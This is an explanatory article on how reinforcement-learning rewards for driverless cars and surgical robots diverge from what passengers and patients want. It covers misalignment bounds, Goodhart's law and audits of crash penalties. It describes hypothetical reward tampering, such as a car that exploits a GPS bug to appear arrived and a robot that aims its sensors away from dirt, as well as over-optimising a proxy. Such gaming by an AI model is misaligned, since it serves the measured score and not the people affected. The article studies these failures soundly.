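# Why an agent's reward can differ from its user's utility in self-driving cars and robotic surgery

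## Reward and user utility: what each one is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a formula written by its designers scores the results, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to raise the score. Engineers have used this method to train programs that drive cars and others that move surgical instruments. A passenger wants a safe and pleasant trip, and a patient wants an operation that heals, but no sensor measures either of these directly. The designers therefore reward a proxy, a quantity that they can measure and hope will rise and fall with what the person wants.

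The robotaxi company Waymo offers driverless rides in 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). The regulator counted 1,528,823 such rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Surgeons still steer surgical robots from a console (teleoperation), and research on rewards for surgery takes place in simulators and laboratories.

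### How an agent learns from reward

The agent is the program that chooses actions, and the environment is whatever those actions affect, including people. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) includes braking and rotating a robot arm among its examples of actions. At every step, the agent receives an observation, updates its internal record of the situation and picks an action using a rule called its policy. The environment then changes and supplies the next observation. Murphy (2024) describes this loop in general form in *Reinforcement Learning*, and it is the same for a self-driving taxi as for a surgical robot. A trajectory is one complete run of the task, such as a single drive.

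The reward function is the formula that gives the agent a number at each step. Add up those numbers over one trajectory and the sum is the return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define it as this sum, here written out term by term:

$$G(\tau) = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{T-1}, \qquad \text{with each } r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the agent's action at that step, $s_{t+1}$ is the next situation, and $R$ is the reward function. A trajectory with $T$ situations has $T-1$ moves between them, so it has $T-1$ rewards. Traffic differs from one drive to the next, so a single return is weak evidence about a policy. Learning algorithms therefore try to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over all the drives the policy would produce.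 Roughly, they alternate between estimating that average and changing the policy to raise it.

Many systems also multiply a reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, for each step it is delayed. In Murphy's example, the factor is 0.99 and the agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal. That point is worth 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. A designer who sets a discount factor therefore penalizes delay, even when the reward function has no term for time.

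### User utility, and a drive that earns more and pleases less

User utility is how good an outcome is for the person served, such as the passenger or the patient. Other people, including pedestrians, have a stake too. Knox and colleagues also use the term "utility function" for $G$, which a designer writes down, whereas user utility is not written down anywhere.

Suppose a designer gives a driving agent a reward of −1 for each minute on the road and nothing else. The agent can finish a drive in 18 minutes by rushing up to every red light and braking hard, or in 20 minutes by driving smoothly. The rough drive has the higher return, −18 compared with −20, but the passenger would prefer the smooth one. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, the returns become about −16.5 and −18.2, so the rough drive still has the higher return.

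The agent correctly found the trajectory with the highest return, and a better learning algorithm would only find it more reliably. One fix is to subtract points for hard braking. If the rough drive contains four hard stops, any penalty above half a point per stop puts the smooth drive ahead. Someone then has to decide how sharply the car must brake for a stop to count as hard, and whether stopping for a child in the road should carry the same penalty as stopping for a light that the agent could have seen coming.

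A reward that includes a term for comfort can still differ from the user's utility. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* has an example in which two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a road along the beach. The cars' objective is based on speed and comfort, and it gives 6 to the motorway and 2 to the beach road. The passengers' objective may be different, since someone on holiday might well prefer the beach road for its view.

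Reward and utility differ in the same way in surgery, but the delay between them is longer. A reward for stitching can depend on times and distances measured during the task, while most of what the patient cares about happens in the following weeks.

Treating utility as one number is a simplification. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture much of the content of human values, and that a utility scale ignores the possibility that some values can't be measured against each other. For example, a patient choosing between a longer life and keeping their voice may have no rate at which they would trade one for the other. The simplification probably does little harm when comparing two taxi rides across town, but it could do much more in surgery.

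### Why the designer's formula misses

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) give four reasons why a preprogrammed reward is unlikely to match its designer's utility. They call a reward function preprogrammed if the designer fixes it before the agent starts and does not correct it while the agent runs. The designer may write the function by hand or estimate it from human demonstrations.

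The designer does not fully know their own preferences. Few people could say how many extra minutes of travel they would accept for a smoother ride, and the answer probably changes when they are late for a train. Designing a self-driving taxi is harder still, because the designer has to guess a stranger's preferences.

Even when the designer knows a preference, the code may not capture it correctly. Everitt and Hutter mention bugs, limited computing resources and limited programming time as possible reasons. A human driver can follow the instruction "Brake gently unless there is a good reason not to", but a program needs an explicit test for what counts as a good reason.

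The agent's sensors also limit its reward function, which has access only to the agent's actions and observations, not to the world itself. An accelerometer can measure a car's deceleration but not a passenger's nausea, and a surgical camera can show that a wound is closed but not whether it will leak later. *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002) describes this difficulty as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for delegating a job to someone whose aims differ from yours. In the paper's version, the user and the machine also lack a common frame for the problem, because the machine can perceive and do only a limited range of things. The paper identifies necessary conditions for trust between the two and proves that it is always possible to create them, though they may not be sufficient.

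Finally, the agent may influence its reward in ways the designer never intended, by altering its reward function, its reward signal or its own observations. Everitt and Hutter mention a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing dirt and so points its sensors at the clean part of the room. They acknowledge that most of these examples are hypothetical. An agent that controls only steering, throttle and brake has few ways to alter its own reward, so the other three reasons matter more for today's cars.

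According to a note in the 2018 report, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) supersedes it. The later paper separates the intended reward, which would encourage the task the user has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. It deals only with tampering, meaning inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward. Both works describe a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at the destination, and in the later paper the car stops driving. The 2018 report classifies this as faulty observation, while the later paper classifies it as tampering with the input to the reward function. Everitt and colleagues say that their remedies leave open how to specify a good reward. The 2018 account is still more useful for a reward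 that measures the wrong thing, as in the 18-minute drive.

### A bound on the damage

The 2018 report also puts a number on the gap. Write $\dot u$ for the designer's true utility and $\tilde u$ for the agent's utility, which for an ordinary agent is its discounted sum of rewards. Everitt and Hutter rescale both to an average of 0 and an average square of 1, so that the choice of units makes no difference. Misalignment is then the expected absolute difference between the two, taken over what the agent actually does under its policy $\pi$. (Strictly, $\dot u$ is here the designer's expected utility given what the agent has done and observed.) Their result is that true value is at least the agent's own expected utility minus misalignment:

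$$\mathbb{E}[\dot u \mid \pi] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\tilde u \mid \pi] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tilde u - \dot u|\,\big|\;\pi\big]$$

This follows because true value equals the agent's expected utility minus the difference between the two expectations, and that difference is at most the expected absolute difference.

The two drives illustrate the bound. Suppose the designer shares the passenger's taste, and both utilities are rescaled as if the two drives were equally likely. The rough drive then scores +1 for the agent and −1 for the passenger, and the smooth drive scores the reverse, so the two utilities differ by 2 on either drive. An agent that always finds the rough drive has an expected utility of 1, so the bound guarantees the passenger at least 1 − 2 = −1, which is exactly what the passenger gets. A less capable agent that never discovers the trick with the red lights always delivers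 the smooth drive. Its expected utility is −1, so the bound guarantees the passenger at least −3, but the passenger gets +1.

This is why a weak optimiser can be useful under a poor reward. The inequality gives only a lower bound on true value, and an agent that is bad at raising its return may do much better than that bound. Everitt and Hutter thought in 2018 that most AI systems had rewards that would lead to bad results under extreme optimisation, but that limited ability and physical restrictions kept their behaviour acceptable. They expected that for highly intelligent systems, true value would fall rapidly as misalignment grew. The inequality does not prove this, because it doesn't limit how high true value can be.

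The expectation in the bound is taken over what the agent actually does, so a reward function can be badly wrong about a manoeuvre without harming anyone until the agent learns that manoeuvre. A designer who tests the reward on a mediocre policy may therefore miss the error. The bound can't measure the safety of a real car, because calculating it would require the true utility, and the designer's imperfect knowledge of that utility was the first reason for the gap.

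This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Everitt and Hutter quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The reward of minus 1 point per minute is an example. Early in training, the agent takes wrong turns and hesitates at junctions, so learning to save time raises both its return and the passenger's utility. Once the wrong turns are gone, it can save more time only by braking late and taking tight gaps, which raises return but lowers utility. Imbue's podcast page *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021) summarises a formal model of this pattern from the paper *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In the model, the system receives the user's goals only through proxies, and utility is positive at first but turns negative as the system over-optimises.

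### A different gap, and other names for reward

What a trained policy pursues can also differ from the reward. The learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy, but the finished policy usually chooses its actions without access to any reward, so it may have learned a habit that merely coincided with high reward during training. Suppose the motorway was the fastest route in every training drive. A policy that minimises minutes and a policy that heads for the motorway would have earned identical returns, and nobody could tell them apart until the motorway was jammed. Everitt and colleagues, using terms from earlier work by Hubinger and others, call this a matter of inner alignment and confine their paper to outer alignment, which concerns the training process and its reward. As a rough test, if the return is high and the passenger is unhappy, the reward is at fault; if the return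 collapses on unfamiliar roads, the policy is the likely cause. The reward is at fault in the 18-minute drive, since a policy that pursued it perfectly would still brake too hard.

Reward also goes by other names. A motion planner, the part of a driving system that compares possible paths, minimises a cost, which Knox and colleagues describe as a return with the sign reversed. Their table of terms also lists "score" and "performance metric" as names for $G$. A benchmark score ranks whole drives, and a written rule sorts them more coarsely, into permitted and forbidden. All of these rank trajectories, and the ranking can differ from the passenger's. A planner that adds 1 unit of cost per minute will choose the rough drive, just as the trained agent did, so evidence about planners and benchmarks bears on reward as well.

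Many real driving systems combine such formulas with imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy recorded human behaviour and needs no reward function. The agent can learn things that nobody managed to write into a formula, since people seldom explain why they brake gently, for example, but it also learns their bad habits. Engineers still need a score to judge whether the agent drives well enough to carry passengers.

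## Choosing what a driving reward measures

Whoever writes a driving reward must first decide which outcomes of a drive count. Knox and colleagues list eight that a reward might measure, which they call attributes: progress to the destination, time spent driving, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel consumption, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on the world outside the car. The last of these includes effects on people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists, the public body that maintains the road, pollution and the climate.

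The designer must also decide whose interests count. The same paper lists passengers, buyers, taxi companies, car makers, regulators, research funders, nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents, and society at large. Their interests differ. For example, a taxi company pays for fuel and tyres, while a passenger on a fixed fare has little reason to care about either. The right balance may vary between regions, or between trips by the same car, so the designer needs either many reward functions or one that takes the context as an input. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward function serves a given set of stakeholders.

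A reward does not account for attributes the designer leaves out, such as comfort in the case of the reward of −1 per minute. Counting an outcome twice is also a mistake. If a reward penalizes both collisions and repair costs, it penalizes the agent twice for damage to its own car, unless the collision penalty excludes repairs.

Published driving rewards measure some aspects of driving much more often than others. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It cites more than 70 papers for a collision penalty but only four for a penalty on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that the rewards it examined consistently omitted fuel and other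 costs.

### Progress to the destination

The simplest reward for progress is a bonus on arrival. It measures what the passenger ordered, but an untrained agent may never arrive, and then it learns nothing from the bonus. Some designers add smaller bonuses along the way. Abouelazm and colleagues describe one reward that also gives bonuses at 40% and 60% of the trip. Many others use a measure that gives a reward at every step.

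Speed and distance travelled are easy to measure, but an agent rewarded for either can earn reward by driving away from the destination. Some designers instead set a target speed and penalise deviations from it. The target is often the speed limit, so the agent earns the maximum reward for driving at the limit even in fog.

Rewarding the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the destination encourages it to head that way, but the route may first lead away from the destination. Suppose the destination is just across a river and the only bridge is two kilometres upstream. The agent loses reward all the way to the bridge, so until it has learned to cross, it gets the most reward by parking on the near bank.

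Distance along the route avoids this problem. Knox and colleagues consider a reward equal to the share of the route that the car completes in each step:

$$p_t = \frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{d_0}$$

Here $d_t$ is the length of route remaining at step $t$, and $d_0$ is the length of the whole route. The rewards add up to 1 over a completed trip, however many bends the route has.

Even this measure can give two services the same score when one is better. Suppose one service always stops exactly halfway, while another completes half its trips and never starts the rest. The first earns 0.5 on every trip, and the second also averages 0.5 because it earns 1 on half its trips and 0 on the others. For their own commutes, Knox and colleagues would certainly prefer the second service. A passenger whose trip never starts can call another car from home, but one whose car stops halfway is left at the roadside.

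The formula wrongly treats covering half the distance as worth half as much as arriving. Suppose arriving is worth 1 to the passenger, staying put 0, and being left halfway $v$. The first service, which leaves every passenger halfway, is then worth $v$, and the second, which completes half its trips and declines the rest, is worth 0.5. The passenger prefers the second whenever $v$ is below 0.5, and for most trips $v$ is probably negative. Adding an arrival bonus $b$ ranks the services correctly, since the second now earns $0.5 + 0.5b$ and the first still earns 0.5. But a car that can't finish the trip still earns more by leaving its passenger halfway than by declining to set off.

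No single value of $v$ suits every trip. Knox and colleagues suspect that a drop-off is generally worth least when it is far from both the start and the destination. The value also depends on the errand, since someone going to a drugstore may need urgent medicine or only want a snack. They suggest letting passengers tell the car when arriving matters a great deal to them.

### Safety

Many designers subtract a fixed penalty for each collision. The penalty targets an outcome that nearly everyone wants to avoid, although its size is hard to choose. Its weakness is that a scrape in a car park costs as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. One formula reported by Abouelazm and colleagues takes speed into account:

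$$r = -x\,(v^2 + 0.5)$$

In this formula, $x$ is a constant and $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second when it hits something. A collision at 2 m/s gets a penalty of $4.5x$, and one at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) gets $196.5x$. The formula has no term for what the car hit, so some designers set separate penalties for pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects. Others base the penalty on damage, which is possible to calculate in a simulator but extremely difficult on a real road.

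A collision penalty also does not measure near misses. A car that passes within a hand's width of a cyclist receives the same reward as one that leaves two metres. Designers therefore add measures of risk, such as time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives a time to collision of 2 seconds. The reward includes a penalty when this time falls below a threshold, and the penalty can grow as the time shrinks.

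In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues consider time to collision more suitable than plain distance, because a small gap is not necessarily dangerous. Cars in a traffic jam stand a few metres apart with little risk. However, time to collision misses tailgating. If a car follows 5 metres behind a lorry and both travel at 100 km/h, the time to collision is infinite until the lorry brakes. Time headway, which is the gap divided by the following car's speed, does capture the danger, because it is only 0.18 seconds. They recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous measure of risk. The continuous measure needs care, because an agent rewarded for its distance from other cars can also earn that reward by never joining a busy road.

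### Comfort

Comfort is harder to measure, and Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications whose rewards leave it out. The usual proxies are acceleration and jerk. If a car takes two seconds to build up to braking at 3.5 metres per second squared, the jerk is 1.75 metres per second cubed. If it takes half a second, the jerk is 7, and the passenger lurches forward.

Ordinary sensors can measure acceleration and jerk continuously without troubling the passenger. But a penalty for hard braking also applies to necessary emergency stops, and neither quantity measures fear. Knox and colleagues describe a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like, leaving the passenger briefly unsure whether the driver has noticed the need to slow down. If the car is moving at a steady speed then, acceleration and jerk are both zero, and the reward is the same as if the passenger were perfectly comfortable.

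*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants continuously rated their comfort during calm and dynamic driving, with and without a pedestrian. The pedestrian did not affect the lowest comfort rating in the calm style, but led to the most severe discomfort in the dynamic style. Comfort generally rose after the calm car had stopped, and some participants said that its timely braking increased their trust. A penalty on braking would only lower the reward for that stop. Software that reads facial expressions did not detect when people felt unsafe, so a camera pointed at the passenger may not solve this problem either.

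Knox and colleagues warn that passengers' ratings of their rides are biased and that asking for one after every trip may be too disruptive. A reward based on ratings would also come only after thousands of small steering and braking decisions, without showing which of them the passenger disliked.

The paper suggests that whether the passenger uses the service again might be a more useful measure. Choosing to pay for another ride is better evidence than a prediction that one would, but the choice depends on much besides driving. Riders in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) valued the car's sustained attentiveness, but they also valued having no driver who smoked or swore, and being free to do what they wanted in the cabin. If repeat use were the reward, the driving policy would also be rewarded for things unrelated to how it drives, such as a smoke-free cabin.

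### How passengers want to be driven

A designer with a perfect measure of comfort would still need to know what driving style people like. Many researchers assumed that people want a car that drives the way they do. If so, the designer could learn what to reward from recordings of a person's own driving.

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang et al., 2018) tested this assumption on 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile track themselves. In a later session they rode as passengers through four test tasks, each in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and the order of tasks so that nobody would recognise their own driving. They scored how defensive each style was from features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

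On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. The difference was significant on two of the four tasks, and nine of the 15 students preferred a different style from their own on at least one task. On each task, 80% to 93% chose the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% had identified their own style wrongly. Recordings of people's driving may therefore not show how they want to be driven.

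But the students did not always prefer more caution. On the first task, several preferred the defensive car even though they had driven more defensively themselves. One complained that a replay left too much room, not knowing that it showed their own driving. A reward that keeps rising with distance would favor more distance than these passengers want. The study was small, the simulator didn't move, and the students could only pick the best of four styles.

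Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a moving simulator. They analysed ratings from 32 people who rode along rural roads in clear weather and in rain. The most comfortable style was a passive one, which accelerated gently, cut corners less and moved away from oncoming traffic. Its mean comfort rating was 8.40, compared with 7.92 for a car that stayed in the centre of its lane, 7.06 for a replay of the person's own driving and 5.80 for a sporty style. Many published rewards penalise any distance from the lane centre. In this study, such a penalty would have steered an agent toward the second most comfortable style.

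Only 15% of the participants clearly noticed that the styles reacted differently to oncoming traffic, but the participants felt significantly less relaxed when a car approached in every style except the passive one. People can evidently respond to a feature of the driving that they could not name, which is a reason to ask them for ratings rather than ask them what to put in the reward. Another ten people had dropped out with motion sickness, so the averages probably leave out some of the passengers most sensitive to a car's movements.

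Trust matters too. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, gave 103 French speakers written descriptions of drives that varied the road, the weather and the traffic. For each one, the participants stated how fast they would drive and how fast they would want an automated car to drive. The car was one that could hand control back to them. On a motorway in clear weather, the averages were 128 km/h for themselves and 125 km/h for the car. Across all conditions, the researchers fitted this line:

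$$\text{car's preferred speed} - \text{own speed} = -9.83 + 2.01 \times \text{trust}$$

On a trust scale from 1 to 5, people with the lowest trust wanted the car to drive about 8 km/h slower than they would drive themselves, while people with the highest trust wanted almost exactly their own speed. Trust explained only about 15% of the variation, and people were imagining a drive, so they might answer differently after a real one. If trust grows with experience, which a survey taken at one time can't show, a reward based on first-time riders may be too cautious for regular customers.

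Haselberger and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies disagree about whether people prefer a car that drives as they do. Evidence that people prefer a gentle style is much broader, though most of it comes from simulators and questionnaires rather than paying passengers.

### Passengers and the public

A gentle ride often suits other people on the road as well as passengers. Experts consulted for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) thought that comfortable driving mattered for how other road users interpret the car's actions. But one of them advised against unnecessary yielding when it could confuse or unsettle passengers, and a pedestrian waiting to cross might well think the same yielding was necessary.

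A passenger's quick trip can also cause problems for other drivers. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), some human drivers described the automated cars around them as aggressive or reckless. All participants said they had changed their driving to some degree in response to other vehicles' behaviour. Some sped up to get in front, while others kept a larger distance. A reward based only on the automated car's trip leaves out these reactions, even if they make the road more dangerous.

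The conflict is sharpest when someone will die whatever the car does. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents about cars that must choose between their passengers and pedestrians. In the first, with 182 participants, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, with 451 participants, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved.

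People were much less willing to buy such a car. In the third survey, 259 participants imagined riding with a family member. Their median likelihood of buying, on a scale up to 100, was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. Regulation also made people less willing to buy. In the sixth survey, with 393 participants, the median likelihood was 59 without a rule requiring cars to minimise deaths and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that such a rule could increase deaths overall if it delayed the adoption of safer cars.

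These surveys measured stated intentions about a product that hardly anyone had used, and every scenario had certain outcomes. They did not cover the small probabilities involved in real driving, such as when a car passes a cyclist closely, saving its passenger a few seconds but adding a slight risk for the cyclist. The surveys do show that the same person can give one answer as a citizen and another as a customer. A company that judges its reward by sales or repeat custom learns only what people prefer as customers.

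### What happens to the attributes left out

Any reward a designer can write will omit something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study when such an omission harms the user. In their model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and the user's utility $U(s)$ rises with each one. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states are possible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so at the limit the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The reward depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent raises the reward as far as the constraint allows.

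Their first theorem shows that if the agent settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward is at its lowest possible value. Suppose the reward includes speed but not comfort, and comfort is still above its minimum. The agent could then give up a little comfort to gain a little speed without losing any reward for the lost comfort, so it has not yet reached its highest reward. This happens even though the reward does not penalize comfort.

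The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends online content. It has four attributes, utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The same arithmetic can describe a car whose attributes are progress, safety, comfort and consideration for other road users, each with a floor of 0. Suppose the reward is progress plus safety:

| | Progress | Safety | Comfort | Consideration | Reward | Utility |
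|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid car at the start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best state for the user | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest reward | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

If training takes the car through the middle row, utility rises from 18 to 20 and then falls to 14.1, which is the pattern Goodhart's law describes.

In this example, the loss stops when comfort and consideration reach 0. The paper's main theorem covers cases where the floors can be much lower. It assumes, loosely, that a world changed too much in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, however bad, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute guarantees that fully optimising the reward leaves utility at or below that level.

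Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that are sufficient for this. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility it adds per unit of the constraint it uses up:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

Sensitivity must never rise as the agent gains more of the attribute, and must eventually approach zero. For example, the tenth minute saved on a trip must not be worth more than the first, relative to what the agent gives up in other attributes to save it. Utility and the constraint must also each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and each extra unit of an attribute must use up at least some minimum amount of the constraint.

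Several of the model's assumptions may fail on a road. Attributes do not always compete. Braking early for a pedestrian can improve both safety and comfort, so a reward for safety alone may still produce some comfort. The attributes also have very different floors. Tyres and brakes limit how rough a ride can be, so leaving comfort out of the reward does limited harm, but leaving out pedestrians could kill people. The model also assumes that the agent optimises its reward completely, whereas engineers can stop training or change the reward when they dislike the result.

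The model is too optimistic in other respects. It assumes that the reward measures its chosen attributes correctly, but even progress is hard to measure, as the service that always stops halfway shows. It also assumes a single user, so it cannot represent a passenger and a cyclist who want different things.

The paper recommends that a designer who can include only a few attributes choose those with the highest sensitivity in the current state. If the agent also lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a rewarded one, any small increase in reward increases utility. This guarantee holds only near that state. For a car that still hits things, the designer would probably include collisions first. Once collisions are rare, passengers may care more about a smoother ride, and the designer has to choose again.

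## Setting the weights: how many crashes a reward accepts

After choosing what to measure, the designer has to combine the measurements into one number. Progress is measured in kilometres, jerk in metres per second cubed and collisions as a count, so the designer must decide how much of one is worth how much of another. The relative weights of progress and collisions imply a crash rate at which driving scores no better than staying parked. Anyone can calculate this rate from a published reward function, and the results have been alarming.

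### Adding, multiplying and forbidding

Most designers use a weighted sum. They multiply each attribute by a weight and add the results, so a fixed amount of one attribute always makes up for a fixed amount of another. If a kilometre of progress adds 10 points and a crash subtracts 100, ten extra kilometres cancel out a crash. In *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026), the reward for cars crossing an intersection is a sum of five terms. The designers tuned the weights over repeated training runs and gave priority to avoiding collisions, which in a sum only means giving collisions a larger weight.

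Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, make the weights easier to interpret by scaling the reward terms to a common range. They then give progress a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort 0.0625. A large gain in comfort can still outweigh a small loss of progress.

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) instead multiplies the car's progress at each step by factors for route, lane position, speed, time to collision and comfort. Each factor is 1 for good driving and can fall to 0.1 for bad driving, except comfort, which can fall only to 0.5. A car whose time-to-collision factor is 0.1 would have to cover ten times the distance to earn the same reward as a careful car, but the formula caps progress at the speed limit. Since no factor reaches 0, bad driving still earns more than standing still, apart from some extra penalties for near-critical situations. If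 the car collides with something, the return for that 3.2-second stretch is replaced with −5, however severe the crash.

Designers can use a hard constraint instead of weighing crashes against other goals. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) builds the reward as a small state machine and uses software to verify that other rewards cannot compensate for a lost safety reward. A constraint can also be separate from the reward. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says its learned planner proposes several trajectories and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions before the truck follows one.

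Taken literally, a rule that safety always comes first would keep every car parked, because driving always carries some risk. The designer therefore has to name a limit $\delta$:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[\text{progress}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{crash}) \le \delta$$

Choosing $\delta$ is about as hard as choosing a weight. The formula also doesn't reward making the car any safer once it is under the limit.

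### A parked car and a crash

Few people can say how many points a reward function should subtract for a crash, but some pairs of outcomes are easy to rank. Knox and colleagues compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They presume that any appropriate group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car, so a reward function is wrong if it gives the drive that ends in a crash the higher return.

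Suppose a car earns 100 points for a 10 km trip, spread evenly over the distance, and 0 for staying parked. If it crashes halfway, it has earned 50 points and loses $C$ points as a penalty, so its return is $50 - C$. If $C$ is less than 50, crashing halfway gives a higher return than staying parked.

This mistake is easy to make. If the car drives at 36 km/h and receives a reward ten times a second, it earns a hundredth of a point each time. A penalty of 40 is too small, but it looks large because it is 4,000 times as big as each reward.

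### The indifference point

A reward function can rank the parked car correctly and still be far too lenient. To find out how lenient it is, Knox and colleagues add a third drive, one that reaches the destination. They then ask what success rate $p$ would make a gamble between arriving and crashing worth exactly as much as parking:

$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

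This $p$ is the indifference point. An agent that succeeds more often than $p$ gets a higher expected return from driving, and one that succeeds less often gets a higher return from staying parked. With $C = 100$, a crash halfway is worth −50, so

$$0 = 100p - 50(1-p), \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Driving is worthwhile under this reward even if the car crashes on almost two trips out of three.

Trips differ in length, so Knox and colleagues convert $p$ into distance:

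$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the number of completed trips per crash, and the extra 0.5 is the half trip driven before the crash. For $p = 1/3$, the distance per crash is $(0.5 + 0.5) \times 10 = 10$ km.

In this example the formula simplifies to $C/10$, because the car earns 10 points per kilometre and, at the indifference point, the points earned between crashes equal the crash penalty. A designer who wants at least 500,000 km per crash therefore needs a penalty of 5,000,000 points. Few people would guess a number that large, since it is 50,000 times what a successful trip earns.

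### The audit of 2017–2020 rewards

Knox and colleagues applied both tests to research published from 2017 to 2020. They collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied 10 of these closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. They could do the calculation for nine of the 10; in the other, a collision appeared to be impossible.

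Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher score than the parked car. One of them, published with the CARLA simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress. On a 1 km drive, crashing halfway earned 501 points and staying parked earned 0. Rewards like this have no indifference point, because driving scores higher than parking even for a car that crashes on every trip.

The remaining two had thresholds of one crash per 0.11 km and one per 1.02 km. The stricter threshold was for LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. LeTS-Drive gave no reward for arriving. It subtracted 0.1 points for every tenth of a second, 0.1 for each acceleration or braking action, and $1000(v^2 + 0.5)$ for a crash at $v$ metres per second. Knox and colleagues assumed a 40-metre drive and took the driving time from the system's published results. A successful drive then scored −31, a car that stood still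 until the 120-second limit scored −120, and a crash halfway scored about −2,342. (The paper prints −515.71 for the crash, but only −2,342 fits the reward formula and the final result.) These scores give $p = 0.96$, or about 25 successful drives per crash.

Raising the time limit from 120 to 240 seconds would lower the parked car's score to −240 and move the indifference point to one crash per 0.42 km. A designer who only wanted to give the car more time would have more than doubled the crash rate at which driving still scores higher than staying parked.

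For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated crash rates for sober and drunk teenage drivers. For sober teenagers, they used police-reported crash rates for US drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the most crashes per kilometre. For drunk teenagers, they multiplied that rate by 37, a published estimate of how much being over the legal alcohol limit raises the risk. US law lets sober teenagers drive but not drunk ones, so the crash rate that society tolerates is presumably between the two. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed a crash every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the estimated rate for drunk teenagers.

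These figures are rough, partly because Knox and colleagues assumed a trip length of 1 km where a paper gave too little information, and ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it. The simulators also count collisions that a driver would never report to the police, and driving 40 metres through a crowd is harder than driving 40 metres on a motorway. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where safe driving isn't expected. But the gap is 2,000-fold, so even an error of a factor of ten or fifty would not change the result.

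### Rewards from 2025 and 2026

Recent designs more often score a parked car above a crash, but the crash probability at which driving and staying parked score equally is hardly lower than in earlier designs. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses self-play, in which copies of one agent drive among each other in a simulator. The agent gains 1 point for arriving and loses 1 for colliding or leaving the road. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) also gives 1 point for arriving but penalizes faster crashes more. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) penalizes hitting a pedestrian or cyclist more than hitting a vehicle.

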